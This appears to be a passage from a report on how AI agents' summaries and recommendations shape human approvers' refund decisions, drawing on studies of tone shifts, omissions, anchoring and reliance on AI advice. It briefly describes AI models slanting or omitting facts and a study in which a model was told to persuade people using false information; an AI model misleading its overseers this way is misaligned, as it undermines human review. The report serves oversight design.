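One peer reviewer of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* objected that a change of emphasis can be reasonable editing, and that without a comparison with human summarisers, nobody can tell whether the models did worse than people would. The researchers accepted that they had not made this comparison and agreed that nobody knows how large a change of tone must be to affect decisions.

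Newer models are not necessarily better at preserving tone. The final version of the paper added Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, two open models from 2025, which changed the tone of about 27% of the reviews and more than 40% of the interviews. With these included, the average rose to 26.42%.

In about 10% of cases, the summary also resembled the first third of the original text clearly more than the middle third. This bias may favour a customer's first account over a later correction, such as the one in message 17 of the coffee machine chat.

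Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for the leading models of 2026. The most recent evidence comes from summaries already in public use. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 US hotels with 96,630 customer reviews. On a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews.

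Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, which counts positive and negative words and tends to score a long, mostly favourable text close to the maximum. The study was also observational and covered only one website. Still, these summaries erred on the positive side, while the older models in the table mostly toned praise down. A company therefore can't assume its own agent's summaries will lean in a particular direction.

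A positive tone does not always help the customer in a refund dispute. An angry chat counts as negative in tone whether or not the refund is warranted. A calmer summary could weaken a good case, or it could help a customer whose anger would have irritated the approver. A company testing its own agent should therefore look for words that favour one decision, not just for cheerful or gloomy ones.

### Three summaries of the same coffee machine

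The three summaries below use the same facts from the coffee machine case and leave out the recommended decision. Bold type marks the words that differ in what they suggest.

A sympathetic summary might read:

> The customer, whose mother is ill, **has been struggling with** a leaking coffee machine since the first week, **though they also mention** in message 17 that it worked every morning until last Tuesday. They received it **only** 41 days ago and **just missed** the 30-day return window. The 12-month warranty covers **only** a repair. They have **not yet** sent a photo. The shop **was able to help** them with two refunds in the past six months. They **would like** their $240 back and are **understandably** thinking of posting a public review.

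A suspicious one might read:

> The customer **is demanding** $240 for a coffee machine that arrived 41 days ago, **well outside** the 30-day return window. They **claim** that it has leaked since the first week but **admitted** in message 17 that it worked every morning until last Tuesday. They have **failed to provide** a photo and have **already obtained** two refunds in the past six months. They **brought up** an ill mother and **threatened** a public review. The 12-month warranty would cover a repair **if the fault is genuine**.

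And a neutral one:

> The customer **asks for** a $240 refund for a coffee machine. **Company records show** delivery 41 days ago and two refunds to this customer in the past six months. **Company policy** allows returns for 30 days and covers repairs for 12 months. The customer **says** the machine has leaked since the first week, and in message 17 **says** it worked every morning until last Tuesday. The chat **contains no** photo. The customer **also says** that their mother is ill and that they might post a public review.

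The sympathetic summary makes 11 days sound trivial and a repair sound like a poor substitute. An approver who accepts that description will probably approve a $240 payment that the policy does not support.

In the suspicious summary, "failed to provide a photo" sounds as if the customer refused to send one, but the agent never asked. "Already obtained two refunds" suggests a pattern of abuse, but both may have been warranted. "Admitted" implies that the first account was a lie, when the customer may have misremembered or exaggerated.

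An approver who reads the suspicious summary will probably refuse the refund, which is correct. But they may also conclude that the customer is dishonest and close the case. A screen that offers only Approve and Deny won't remind them about the repair. The customer would then be left with a leaking $240 machine that is still under warranty.

The contradiction in message 17 matters a great deal for the refund but hardly affects the repair, because the leak began within the 12-month warranty whether it started in the first week or last Tuesday. The shop may want to inspect the machine first, but the conflicting dates are no reason to turn the customer away.

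An auditor could easily miss this mistake. The approver refused a request for an unwarranted refund, which lowers the unwarranted approval rate. If a company tells its agent to be more sceptical because its summaries accept customers' claims too readily, its figures could improve while customers lose repairs they are owed.

### Rules for neutral wording

No published experiment appears to have tested wording rules on people who approve refunds. The four rules below rest partly on the evidence above and partly on common sense.

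**A summary should attribute every claim to the person who made it.** "The machine has leaked since the first week" should become "The customer says that the machine has leaked since the first week". This is mainly for accuracy, because nobody has checked the claim. It is not known whether approvers are more careful when they read "the customer says". The summary should also use the same verb for everyone, because writing that the customer "claims" and the delivery company "confirms" implies that the company is more believable.

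**The summary should mark which facts the system records confirm.** The approver could then tell the delivery date and the earlier refunds, which come from the records, from the customer's statements. In Levin and Gaeth's tasting result, a label mattered less to people who had better information, which offers some indirect support. The effect may be weaker here, because the approver reads that a record exists but doesn't look at it. Ordinary software should add the marks, since an agent that treats the customer's account as true might mark a claim as confirmed when no record supports it. Each mark should cover a single fact. A tick beside the whole summary would make the customer's account of the leak look as reliable as the delivery date.

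**Summaries should give amounts and dates instead of adjectives.** "Delivered 41 days ago; returns close after 30 days" lets the approver judge whether 11 days is a lot. This rule has somewhat better support, since the San Diego experiment shows that a large change of tone can affect choices. Accurate numbers can also be slanted, as with "75% lean" and "25% fat", and "only 11 days late" is as precise as "41 days after delivery". Giving both the customer's figure and the policy limit is safer.

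Strong language may also backfire on the customer. In *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), 180 people read political news that AI had rewritten in a neutral or extreme tone. The extreme versions provoked more negative emotion and seemed less trustworthy, though the paper describes the effects of tone as minimal. Participants rated the articles but made no decisions. If approvers react similarly, an openly emotional summary may do less harm than a few subtle words like "only" and "just".

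**A summary should describe the consequences of approving and refusing in the same terms.** If it warns of a bad review if the approver refuses, it should also mention that approving costs the company $240. For the coffee machine, a balanced version could be: "If you approve, the company pays the customer $240. If you refuse, the company pays no refund, and the customer can still have the machine repaired under warranty at the company's expense." The second sentence would also have protected the customer from the suspicious summary.

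The rule to describe options in the same terms has the most research behind it, though all of it comes from other settings. Tversky and Kahneman showed that people's choices can depend heavily on whether outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost. In their review of earlier work, Khatiwada and colleagues report that showing competing descriptions together tends to weaken the effect of either one. A summary that uses the same terms for each option should still show differences in cost. If a refund costs $240 and a repair costs $30, it should give both figures.

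### Getting the agent to follow the rules

Telling an agent to be neutral may have very little effect. Alessa and colleagues instructed Llama-3-8B to act as an unbiased summariser, leave nothing out and keep the original tone. The share of summaries with a changed tone rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for the Amazon reviews and fell from 21.9% to 21.0% for the news interviews.

Their most effective method for the reviews made the model less likely to choose negative words. It lowered the share only to 13.6%, while the share of summaries that leaned towards the beginning of the review rose from 7.0% to 18.4%. Current models follow instructions better than Llama-3-8B did, so the same request might work better today, but a company should measure this before relying on it.

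Specific instructions are at least easier to check than a general request for neutrality. A company can ban words such as "only", "just", "demands", "admitted" and "understandably" outside direct quotations, and have ordinary software send back any summary that contains them. It can also run the paired transcripts again and count the loaded words in each pair of summaries. Neither check would catch a summary that uses only neutral words but leaves out an important message.

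## What a summary leaves out and what the approver needs

A false statement gives the approver something to check. If the agent writes that the coffee machine arrived 21 days ago, the approver can open the order and see that it arrived 41 days ago. If the agent leaves out the delivery date, the approver has to think to look for it. Automated checks have the same problem. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that missing information leaves no words in the summary to inspect, so a summary can be fully supported by its source and still lack a condition or quantity that changes the meaning.

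A second AI model may also miss what a summary leaves out. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models were poor at detecting omitted information, and worse when less was missing, so they may be especially likely to overlook a single omitted message. Newer models may do better.

Somebody has to decide what belongs in a summary before anyone can find what it left out. *OmitEHR* (2026), a method for checking AI summaries of hospital records, estimates whether a clinician would have included each sentence of the record, and separately checks whether the AI summary covers it. It learns what clinicians include from summaries they wrote. A company that has just set up an approval step is unlikely to have a good archive of human-written refund summaries, so it has to draw up its own list of what a summary should include.

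### Judging a dispute from one side

People who know they have heard only one side still make too little allowance for the other. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave 137 students six legal disputes, each with a background paragraph containing all the facts. For each dispute, some students also read the plaintiff's arguments, some the defendant's and some neither. A separate group read both sides and voted. The students predicted how many of 20 such voters had sided with the plaintiff. The researchers reminded students who had read only one side's arguments that the voters knew more than they did.

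In a later experiment, 203 other students watched actors playing the lawyers in two of the disputes.

| Arguments the students had | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, written | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, video |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Both sides' | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 7.7 |

The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. In the written experiment, the range averaged 10.4 votes for students who had read one side and 11.1 for those who had read both. The narrower range means that students who had read one side were slightly more confident. Their predictions were no more accurate, and were less accurate when they had read only the plaintiff's arguments. Brenner and colleagues suggest that a consistent story makes people confident, and one side's story is usually consistent.

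An approver who reads the three-sentence coffee machine summary is much like a student who read only the plaintiff's arguments. Seeing one side instead of both shifted students' predictions by one vote in 20 when the arguments were written and by almost three when they were on video. The written effect was modest, but the bias was larger in disputes where both sides had strong arguments, and a company most needs the approver's judgement on similarly borderline requests.

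The students were predicting other people's verdicts rather than giving their own, and they were missing only arguments. An approver who never learns about message 17 is missing a fact and may not suspect it, so the effect on approvals could be larger than in the study. It could also be smaller, because an experienced approver may have learned what customers tend to leave out.

Asking students about the side they hadn't seen removed much of the bias. In the final experiment, half of the 149 students first rated whether the unseen side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between plaintiff-only and defendant-only predictions was 2.7 votes in this group and 7.1 in the other. On average, the students rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker, so the bias seems to have come mainly from not thinking about that side.

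A company could similarly ask approvers, before they decide, how strong the case against the refund is likely to be. Nobody appears to have tried this with refunds, and approvers might answer mechanically after many requests. Answering the question also wouldn't show them what is in message 17.

### Whether silence should count as bad news

An approver might reason that the agent would have mentioned any facts that favored the customer. Two 1981 economics papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, developed the argument behind this kind of inference.

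Suppose sellers have goods of quality 1 to 5, each equally common. A seller can prove the quality or stay silent, but can't lie, and buyers pay more for goods they expect to be better. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better by proving it. The silent sellers would then have a 1, 2 or 3, so buyers would expect a 2, and sellers with a 3 would do better by proving it too. The average among the rest would fall to 1.5, which gives sellers with a 2 the same reason to prove their quality. Only sellers with a 1 gain nothing from proving it, so a rational buyer assumes that a silent seller has a 1.

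Real people do not take the reasoning that far. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. How much the informed players withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average.

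Approvers get little feedback of this kind, because an approved refund closes the case. An article on voluntary disclosure from VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what nondisclosure means. A company could likewise teach its approvers what omissions from a summary mean, but the right lesson is less obvious when an AI agent wrote the summary.

The economists' argument assumes that the writer knows the fact, wants a particular decision and chooses what to reveal, and that the reader knows all this. An agent may never have looked up the earlier refunds, in which case their absence from the summary isn't evidence of anything. It may also omit a fact that helps the customer, such as that they reported the leak in the first week, when it summarises a long chat. An approver who counted that omission against the customer would be penalising them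 for the agent's mistake. But if the customer has persuaded the agent, the omissions may well favour the customer, and the approver ought to be suspicious. The approver can't tell from the summary which of these has happened.

The argument fits the customer better than the agent, because the customer wants the refund and knows when the leak began. If the agent asks every customer for a photo and one doesn't send it, that is some evidence against the request, though the customer may not have got round to it. In the coffee machine case the agent never asked, so the missing photo gives the approver almost no information. The summary therefore needs to record whether the agent asked.

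### How much one missing fact can matter

Suppose 70% of the requests in the queue are warranted. Two refunds in the past six months occur in 5% of warranted requests and 25% of unwarranted ones. These figures are invented, but the calculation works the same way with real ones. Out of 1,000 requests:

| | Warranted | Unwarranted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two refunds in the past six months | 35 | 75 | 110 |
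| No such history | 665 | 225 | 890 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Of the 110 requests with two earlier refunds, only 35 are warranted. As a formula, using Bayes' rule:

P(warranted, given two refunds) = (0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.25) = 0.035 / 0.110 ≈ 0.32

Learning about the refunds lowers the chance that the request is warranted from 70% to about 32%. An approver who doesn't know about them has no reason to treat the request differently from any other.

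If summaries always mention such refunds, one that doesn't slightly raises the chance that the request is warranted, to 75% (665 of the remaining 890 requests). If the agent omits them half the time, regardless of the request's merits, the figure for summaries that don't mention them falls only to 72%. That drop is easy to miss in an average, but those summaries now cover 55 requests that each have only a 32% chance of being warranted.

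Two earlier refunds are a reason for the approver to look more closely, starting with why the company paid them. Refunds for two parcels that never arrived, for example, have little bearing on a claim about a leaking coffee machine. The approver should not refuse everyone with two earlier refunds, since that would turn away 35 customers with a good case.

The same calculation helps a company decide what belongs in a summary. Two earlier refunds are informative because they are five times as common among unwarranted requests. If 10% of customers in both groups mentioned an ill relative, that detail would leave the chance at 70%. A company can estimate these frequencies from requests whose facts somebody has checked independently. It should combine them carefully, because two facts that tend to occur together count for less than their separate figures suggest.

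The closed return window is a policy limit. It rules out an ordinary return rather than just making a refund less likely to be warranted, so the approver needs to know about it even if the company has no statistics on when refunds are warranted.

### What AI summaries drop

Nobody appears to have measured which facts agents omit from refund summaries. Studies of other AI summaries suggest that omissions are not random and that asking the model to be fair does little to prevent them.

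Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Each model summarised every debate in four ways, once from the original multilingual transcript and once from the official English translation, producing 2,000 summaries. Another model then reconstructed each speaker's contribution from each summary. The researchers scored how closely each reconstruction matched the original speech, so speakers the summary ignored got very low scores. Three experts checked a sample of 30 reconstructions, which they judged 96% accurate.

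A speaker's place in the debate affected the score most. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best, while two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured late speakers and omitted many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 had by far the weakest bias. Cunningham and colleagues' fitted curves for the two Claude models put the worst place to speak about two-thirds of the way through. Message 17 of 23 in the coffee machine chat comes slightly later, almost three-quarters of the way through. But a chat between two people is much shorter than a debate, and newer models may use their input more evenly.

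Speakers of languages with less text online also got less faithful coverage, even when the model worked from the English translation. Flaws in the translations or scoring may explain some of this gap. The Claude models included more of what speakers from left-of-centre parties had said, though they didn't misrepresent the other parties more often. A company whose customers write in several languages has reason to check whether its agent omits more from some chats than from others.

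Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not reduce the effect of speaking order, but a more structured method reduced it in all five models. The model first filled in a template for each speech with the issue, position, arguments and proposals. It then grouped these by type across all the speeches and summarised each group before writing the final summary. For GPT-5 and the Claude models, this method also made coverage of the earliest speakers somewhat less faithful. A simpler version without the grouping step gave mixed results.

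Omissions can also depend on who the summary is about. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, along with a second version of each record with the gender swapped. This method resembles paired transcripts, but varies gender instead of persuasiveness. Four models produced 29,616 summaries in total.

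Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 were alike for men and women on every measure. Google's Gemma used physical health terms about 5% more often for men, and mental health terms about 8% more often. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications". Gemma was also more likely to begin a woman's summary with a statement that the text describes her needs, without specifying them.

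Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms to check whether the models had invented diagnoses for one gender or omitted them for the other. The search found only 18 inventions across all the summaries, so the differences came mainly from omission. Both newer models are small and date from 2024, and the records were at most 500 words long, so the result is weak evidence of how a leading 2026 model treats women who ask for refunds. A company can easily run the same test on its own model by swapping the names and pronouns in a set of chats and comparing which facts appear in the summaries.

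The closest example from a working approval process comes from the UK asylum system, where an AI tool summarises interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week trials in 2024. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. They reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster with the summaries, which cut review time by about a third.

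Technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% for inaccuracies or missing information. The Home Office does not report how many of these were missing information. Only 26 caseworkers answered a survey about the summaries. Of these, 77% thought the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% (11 people) thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. Some complained that the summaries didn't show where in the transcript the information came from, which limited how much time the summaries saved.

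A quality check on a sample of decisions found similar results with and without the tool, and none of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summary had influenced a decision. These findings are only partly reassuring, because the specialists had already removed the worst summaries and people may not notice when a summary influences them.

The tool became operational in April 2026. Caseworkers who use it also have a safeguard that many approvers lack. In *Asylum*, the minister Norris (2026) told Parliament that decision-makers must still read all the evidence before deciding. Asked how the department would keep incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris described regular quality checks and a feedback system still in preparation, but did not mention specialists checking every summary first. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a briefing by the campaign group Open Rights Group, calls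 for an independent investigation by the borders and immigration inspectorate.

A company that lets approvers decide from the summary alone relies on summaries far more than the Home Office says it does. If one in eleven of its agent's summaries were bad enough to discard, as in the trial, an approver with 100 requests would see about nine such summaries.

### A minimum list of fields

The company can list in advance the facts every summary must contain, since the approver can't see what is missing and a general instruction may not help. A fact belongs on the list if the policy depends on it, or if it makes a request noticeably more or less likely to be warranted. By that standard, the summary of a refund request for a faulty product needs at least seven fields.

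| Field | Who or what fills it in | Coffee machine case |
|---|---|---|
| Concession requested and price paid | The agent for the request, system records for the price | $240 refund; customer paid $240 |
| Delivery date | System records | 41 days ago |
| Policy limits | Ordinary software, from the policy and the delivery date | Returns closed 11 days ago; repairs covered for 12 months |
| Earlier concessions and their reasons | System records | Two refunds in the past six months |
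| Customer's account, including any changes | The agent, with message numbers | Leaking since the first week; in message 17, worked until last Tuesday |
| Evidence requested and received | The agent for requests, ordinary software for attachments | No photo received; agent did not ask |
| Other remedies available | Ordinary software, from the policy | Repair under warranty |

The price, delivery date and earlier concessions must come straight from system records. If the agent enters them itself, it can leave some out or use the customer's version instead. The agent is needed only to summarize the conversation.

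The original summary included the requested amount, the customer's claim and a recommended decision. The delivery date and policy limits show that only an exception could justify the refund. The two earlier refunds are a reason for caution but not for refusal.

Message 17 removes the main argument for an exception. The evidence field explains the missing photo, and the last field points to the repair.

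Intercom's recommended handover note includes some of the items listed above, but has no separate place for earlier concessions or contradictions. The list is a proposal based on one kind of dispute. For a missing parcel, the approver would need delivery scans instead of a warranty, and for a billing dispute, the invoice. Nobody appears to have tested whether the list improves approvals.

No field should be blank. "None", "not asked" and "not checked" mean different things, and an approver may read a blank as any of them. With "earlier refunds: not checked", the approver knows what to look up. In *AbsenceBench*, models became much better at finding omissions when a placeholder marked where content was missing. That result is about models, but an approver is also more likely to notice a labelled gap.

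The customer's account is the hardest field to fill reliably, because no system record can supply the fact that matters most in the coffee machine case. A field labelled "changes in the account" does not help if the agent misses the change and writes "none". The structured method from the parliamentary study suggests a way to reduce this risk. Before writing the summary, the agent goes through the chat message by message and lists every statement about when the fault began. It then compares the entries, with "since the first week" and "until last Tuesday" next to each other.

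The company can test whether this works by changing one fact. Karkehabadi and colleagues replace a fact in the source, keep the summary unchanged, and measure how far the summary's probability under a language model falls. If it barely falls, the summary probably didn't depend on that fact. A simpler version, which doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, is to edit message 17 so that the customer repeats that the leak began in the first week, then run the agent again. If the new summary gives the same account as the old one, the old one left out the contradiction. As with paired transcripts, the company should run each version several times.

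### The cost of a list that is too long

If a company adds a summary field for everything that went wrong in past bad approvals, approvers may not have time to read the whole summary. Suppose an approver handles 90 requests a day and spends four seconds on each field. Seven fields take 42 minutes a day, and 20 take two hours. An approver with one hour will skim the longer list and may miss message 17 even though it is on the screen.

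*OmitEHR* has a budget setting for this trade-off in hospital records. A larger budget catches more omissions but gives people more to review. Shi and DiFranzo warn that asking for approval too often can lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. They recommend giving different people different views of the same record. For example, an approver could get the seven fields, while an auditor gets the full chat and every lookup the agent made.

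Extra fields can also distract the approver. The customer's total spending and years with the company are easy to pull from a database, and both may make an approver more generous even though they don't make the request more warranted.

Before adding a field to the summary, a company can check audited requests and count how often that information would have changed the correct decision. If it matters in only one kind of dispute, the software can show the field only in those disputes. The company should be more careful about removing fields that rarely matter. For example, a contradiction in the customer's account may turn up in only one request out of 50, but reading "none found" in the other 49 takes the approver just a second or two each time.

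## Showing, delaying or withholding the agent's recommendation

The seven fields give the approver facts to judge, but if the screen opens with "Recommend full refund of $240", the approver reads the recommendation before any of those facts. A company can leave the recommendation at the top, hide it until the approver has made a choice, hide it only for certain requests, or never show it.

No published experiment appears to have compared showing, delaying and withholding an agent's recommendation in refund decisions. The closest evidence comes from studies of doctors, pension savers, students and freelance workers who received AI advice.

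### What a recommendation does to a decision

A recommended decision can anchor the approver. Someone who would have offered the coffee machine customer a $40 goodwill credit might offer $100 after seeing a recommendation of $240. The recommendation can also act as a default, because approving it takes one click and any other outcome may mean writing to the agent or the customer. It is often useful information too, since the agent has processed all 23 messages and the approver may have read none of them.

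Finally, approvers who wrongly follow the agent's recommendation can point to it to defend their decision, but those who wrongly overrule it have to answer for the mistake alone.

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's opinion would help decide who got better-paid work afterwards. Workers who knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases, and their accuracy was 79.1%. Those who knew that the evaluator would also see how often they switched did so in 26.2% of cases, and their accuracy was 76.4%. Workers feared that relying on the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement.

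Approvers might similarly reject good recommendations to look independent if they know that a manager tracks how often they agree with the agent. But Almog's workers were trying to win a contract, and a wrong answer did not cost anyone $240. No study has tested whether approvers use a recommendation to deflect blame when a refund turns out to be a mistake.

### Why a sensible approver might accept everything

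In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their theory, real authority depends on who has the information. The approver has formal authority over the $240, but if only the agent has read the chat and looked up the order, the agent has most of the real authority.

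*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same idea to AI systems. A system that picks the options and describes the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off.

An invented example shows why an approver in this position might reasonably accept every recommendation. Suppose that 90% of the agent's refund recommendations are warranted. Paying an unwarranted refund costs the shop $240, and refusing a warranted one costs it $100 in complaints and lost business. For an approver who knows nothing else about a request, the average costs are:

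accepting: 0.10 × $240 = $24

refusing: 0.90 × $100 = $90

Accepting is cheaper, and remains so as long as more than 71% of the recommendations are warranted (240 / 340). But an approver who follows this rule accepts every unwarranted refund that the agent recommends, so the approval step only adds delay. Telling the approver to be more careful won't help, because they have no information that would let them distinguish unwarranted refunds from warranted ones.

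A five-minute check of the facts by someone paid $30 an hour costs $2.50, and it would save the $24 if it always revealed the right answer. The company should therefore want the check, but an approver with 90 requests a day would need seven and a half hours to check them all. Aghion and Tirole include overload and urgent decisions among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority.

The agent may also do much worse than the overall 90% figure on some groups of requests. Suppose that only 40% of its recommendations are warranted when the return window has closed and the customer has argued for an exception. Accepting one of these recommendations costs $144 on average, and refusing one costs $40. An approver who can see the delivery date and the policy limit can identify these requests and check them first, so showing even those two fields gives the approver back some real authority.

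In Aghion and Tirole's theory, giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative, but the superior loses some control. A company gains less from giving an AI agent such authority, because it can instruct the agent to look things up. It has more reason to worry about the approver's initiative. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) describes a model in which a firm may avoid handing decisions to an AI that performs better, because people would then have less reason to develop their own judgement. Similarly, approvers will probably stop investigating if their findings never change the outcome.

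### How far people move towards AI advice

Researchers often measure the pull of a recommendation as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The approver who moves from $40 to $100 after seeing a recommendation of $240 has moved $60 of the $200 towards it, which is a weight of advice of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people should generally move about halfway towards well-meant, independent advice, but move only about 30% on average.

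Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did it again at least two weeks later with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

With the AI's help, the experts' typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Under the countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

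An approver usually has to choose between yes and no, so the study's results for a pass-or-fail threshold are more relevant. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, and Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate met that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, the expert moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Chance could explain the difference, but the result shows that advice can improve estimates on average without improving the decisions that depend on them.

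The countdown made harmful switches worse, raising their average error from 19 to 28 percentage points, but it did not make them more common. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The study was small, and nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the changes may come from taking a second look. The time pressure also differed from an approver's, which comes from a long queue rather than a countdown.

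In a larger study, *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven investments. The researchers then showed each participant, at random, either an aggressive portfolio recommended by GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one recommended by GPT-4o, and let them change their choices. Both models had received the same information about the investments. Participants' bonuses depended on how their chosen portfolios performed in a simulation.

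People's final portfolios reflected about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. Four in five participants changed something, and those who did typically moved about half as far as recommended. If the same share applied to the coffee machine, recommending a $240 refund instead of a repair would raise the average payment by nearly $90. If reviewers could only approve or deny, it would mean about 37 more approvals in every 100 such requests.

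That is only an illustration, because pension choices have no single right answer, whereas an approver has a policy to apply. The more general concern is that the choice of model partly determined how much risk people in the study took. GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common portfolio in only 32 of 100 identical runs, and GPT-4o did so in 16, so some of the advice people followed was close to arbitrary.

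Although 27% of participants believed that their first portfolio beat the recommendation on both risk and return, only 3% were right. The overconfident participants moved less towards the recommendation, so a company can't assume that the approvers who resist the agent's recommendation have the best judgement.

### Adding reasons to the recommendation

A company could ask the agent to explain why it recommends $240. Choi and colleagues gave half of their participants a short paragraph of reasons. The share of the difference that passed through was 32% without reasons and 41% with them, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.179). By a rough calculation from their figures, reasons could have done anything from lowering the share by 4 percentage points to raising it by 22.

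Greater influence is useful only if the recommendation is right. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that explanations can make people accept more recommendations, even wrong ones. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out alone.

In the coffee machine case, the agent could write, "An exception is fair because the machine leaked while returns were still open." That reason is persuasive but slow to check, because the reviewer has to find message 17. The reviewer could check "Returns closed 11 days ago; the request depends on the customer's statement in message 3, which message 17 contradicts" in a few seconds. If the agent has to give reasons, the company should ask for ones that are this easy to check, including the best reason against the recommendation.

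### Following an assistant that is always wrong

An approver may not notice a bad agent, even after a while. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people often don't, unless somebody tells them the right answers.

In the most useful of their four experiments, 420 students answered 30 reasoning questions with two options each. They then received AI advice on five of these questions and could change their answers. For the first four, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it argued against the student's correct answer. Students were, on average, 95% sure of these answers. Some students chatted with the assistant, and others saw a single message with its answer. Half learned after each question whether they had been right.

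The table gives the share of students whom the assistant talked out of their correct answer on the fifth question.

| | Assistant right on the first four | Assistant wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, students told the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Chat, students not told | 38% | 48% |
| Single message, students told the right answers | 25% | 6% |
| Single message, students not told | 19% | 16% |

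Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% may be due to chance. Most approvers don't get such feedback either.

Feedback made students much less likely to follow the bad assistant, but it did not protect them from a good one's mistakes. After the assistant had given four correct answers, two-thirds of them trusted its wrong answer over something they knew. A support agent could earn approvers' trust in the same way by handling ordinary requests well, then wrongly recommend a refund because a customer persuaded it. Feedback to approvers should therefore break down the agent's record by type of request. For example, "right on 98% of requests within policy and 55% of exceptions" is more useful than "right on 95% of requests".

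Chatting with the model changed far more minds than seeing a bare answer, 42% against 17% overall. A written recommendation with reasons probably falls somewhere between the two. These figures likely overstate the effect on an approver, because Jones and colleagues instructed the model to persuade people as well as it could, even with false information, and the students had nothing at stake. On the other hand, the students had no sympathetic details to sway them, such as a customer's ill mother.

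### Four arrangements for the $240 recommendation

| Arrangement | What would probably happen with the coffee machine | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | The approver starts from $240 and approves it, or bargains it down to a credit without thinking of a repair | Anchoring, which may be worse when the queue is long |
| Approver decides first | The approver reads the seven fields, chooses a repair, then sees the $240 and has to decide whether to change their mind | Takes longer, and some approvers will drop a right answer |
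| Recommendation shown only in some cases | Software hides the $240 because the return window has closed | The approver may take the gap as a reason to refuse everything, including the repair |
| No recommendation | The approver decides from the seven fields | Loses good advice along with bad |

These outcomes depend on the approver seeing the seven fields. Hiding the recommendation would achieve little with the original summary, because "Customer's coffee machine has leaked since the first week" and the mention of an ill mother already push the approver toward a refund. An approver who decides from those sentences before seeing the recommendation may well choose $240 anyway.

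Showing the recommendation first makes the most sense for routine requests, where the agent is usually right and ordinary software can confirm the main facts. If a parcel is back in the warehouse and the customer is within the return window, making the approver work out the answer without the recommendation adds little.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see advice is one of several measures that researchers call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick, automatic responses. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses to consider another diagnosis.

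Buçinca and colleagues applied cognitive forcing to AI advice in an influential 2021 experiment. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that their forcing measures reduced overreliance more than explanations did, and that users gave the worst ratings to the measures that worked best. Approvers with a long queue may dislike an extra step even more.

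Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes a study with 373 participants in which three forcing measures did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They worked especially badly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

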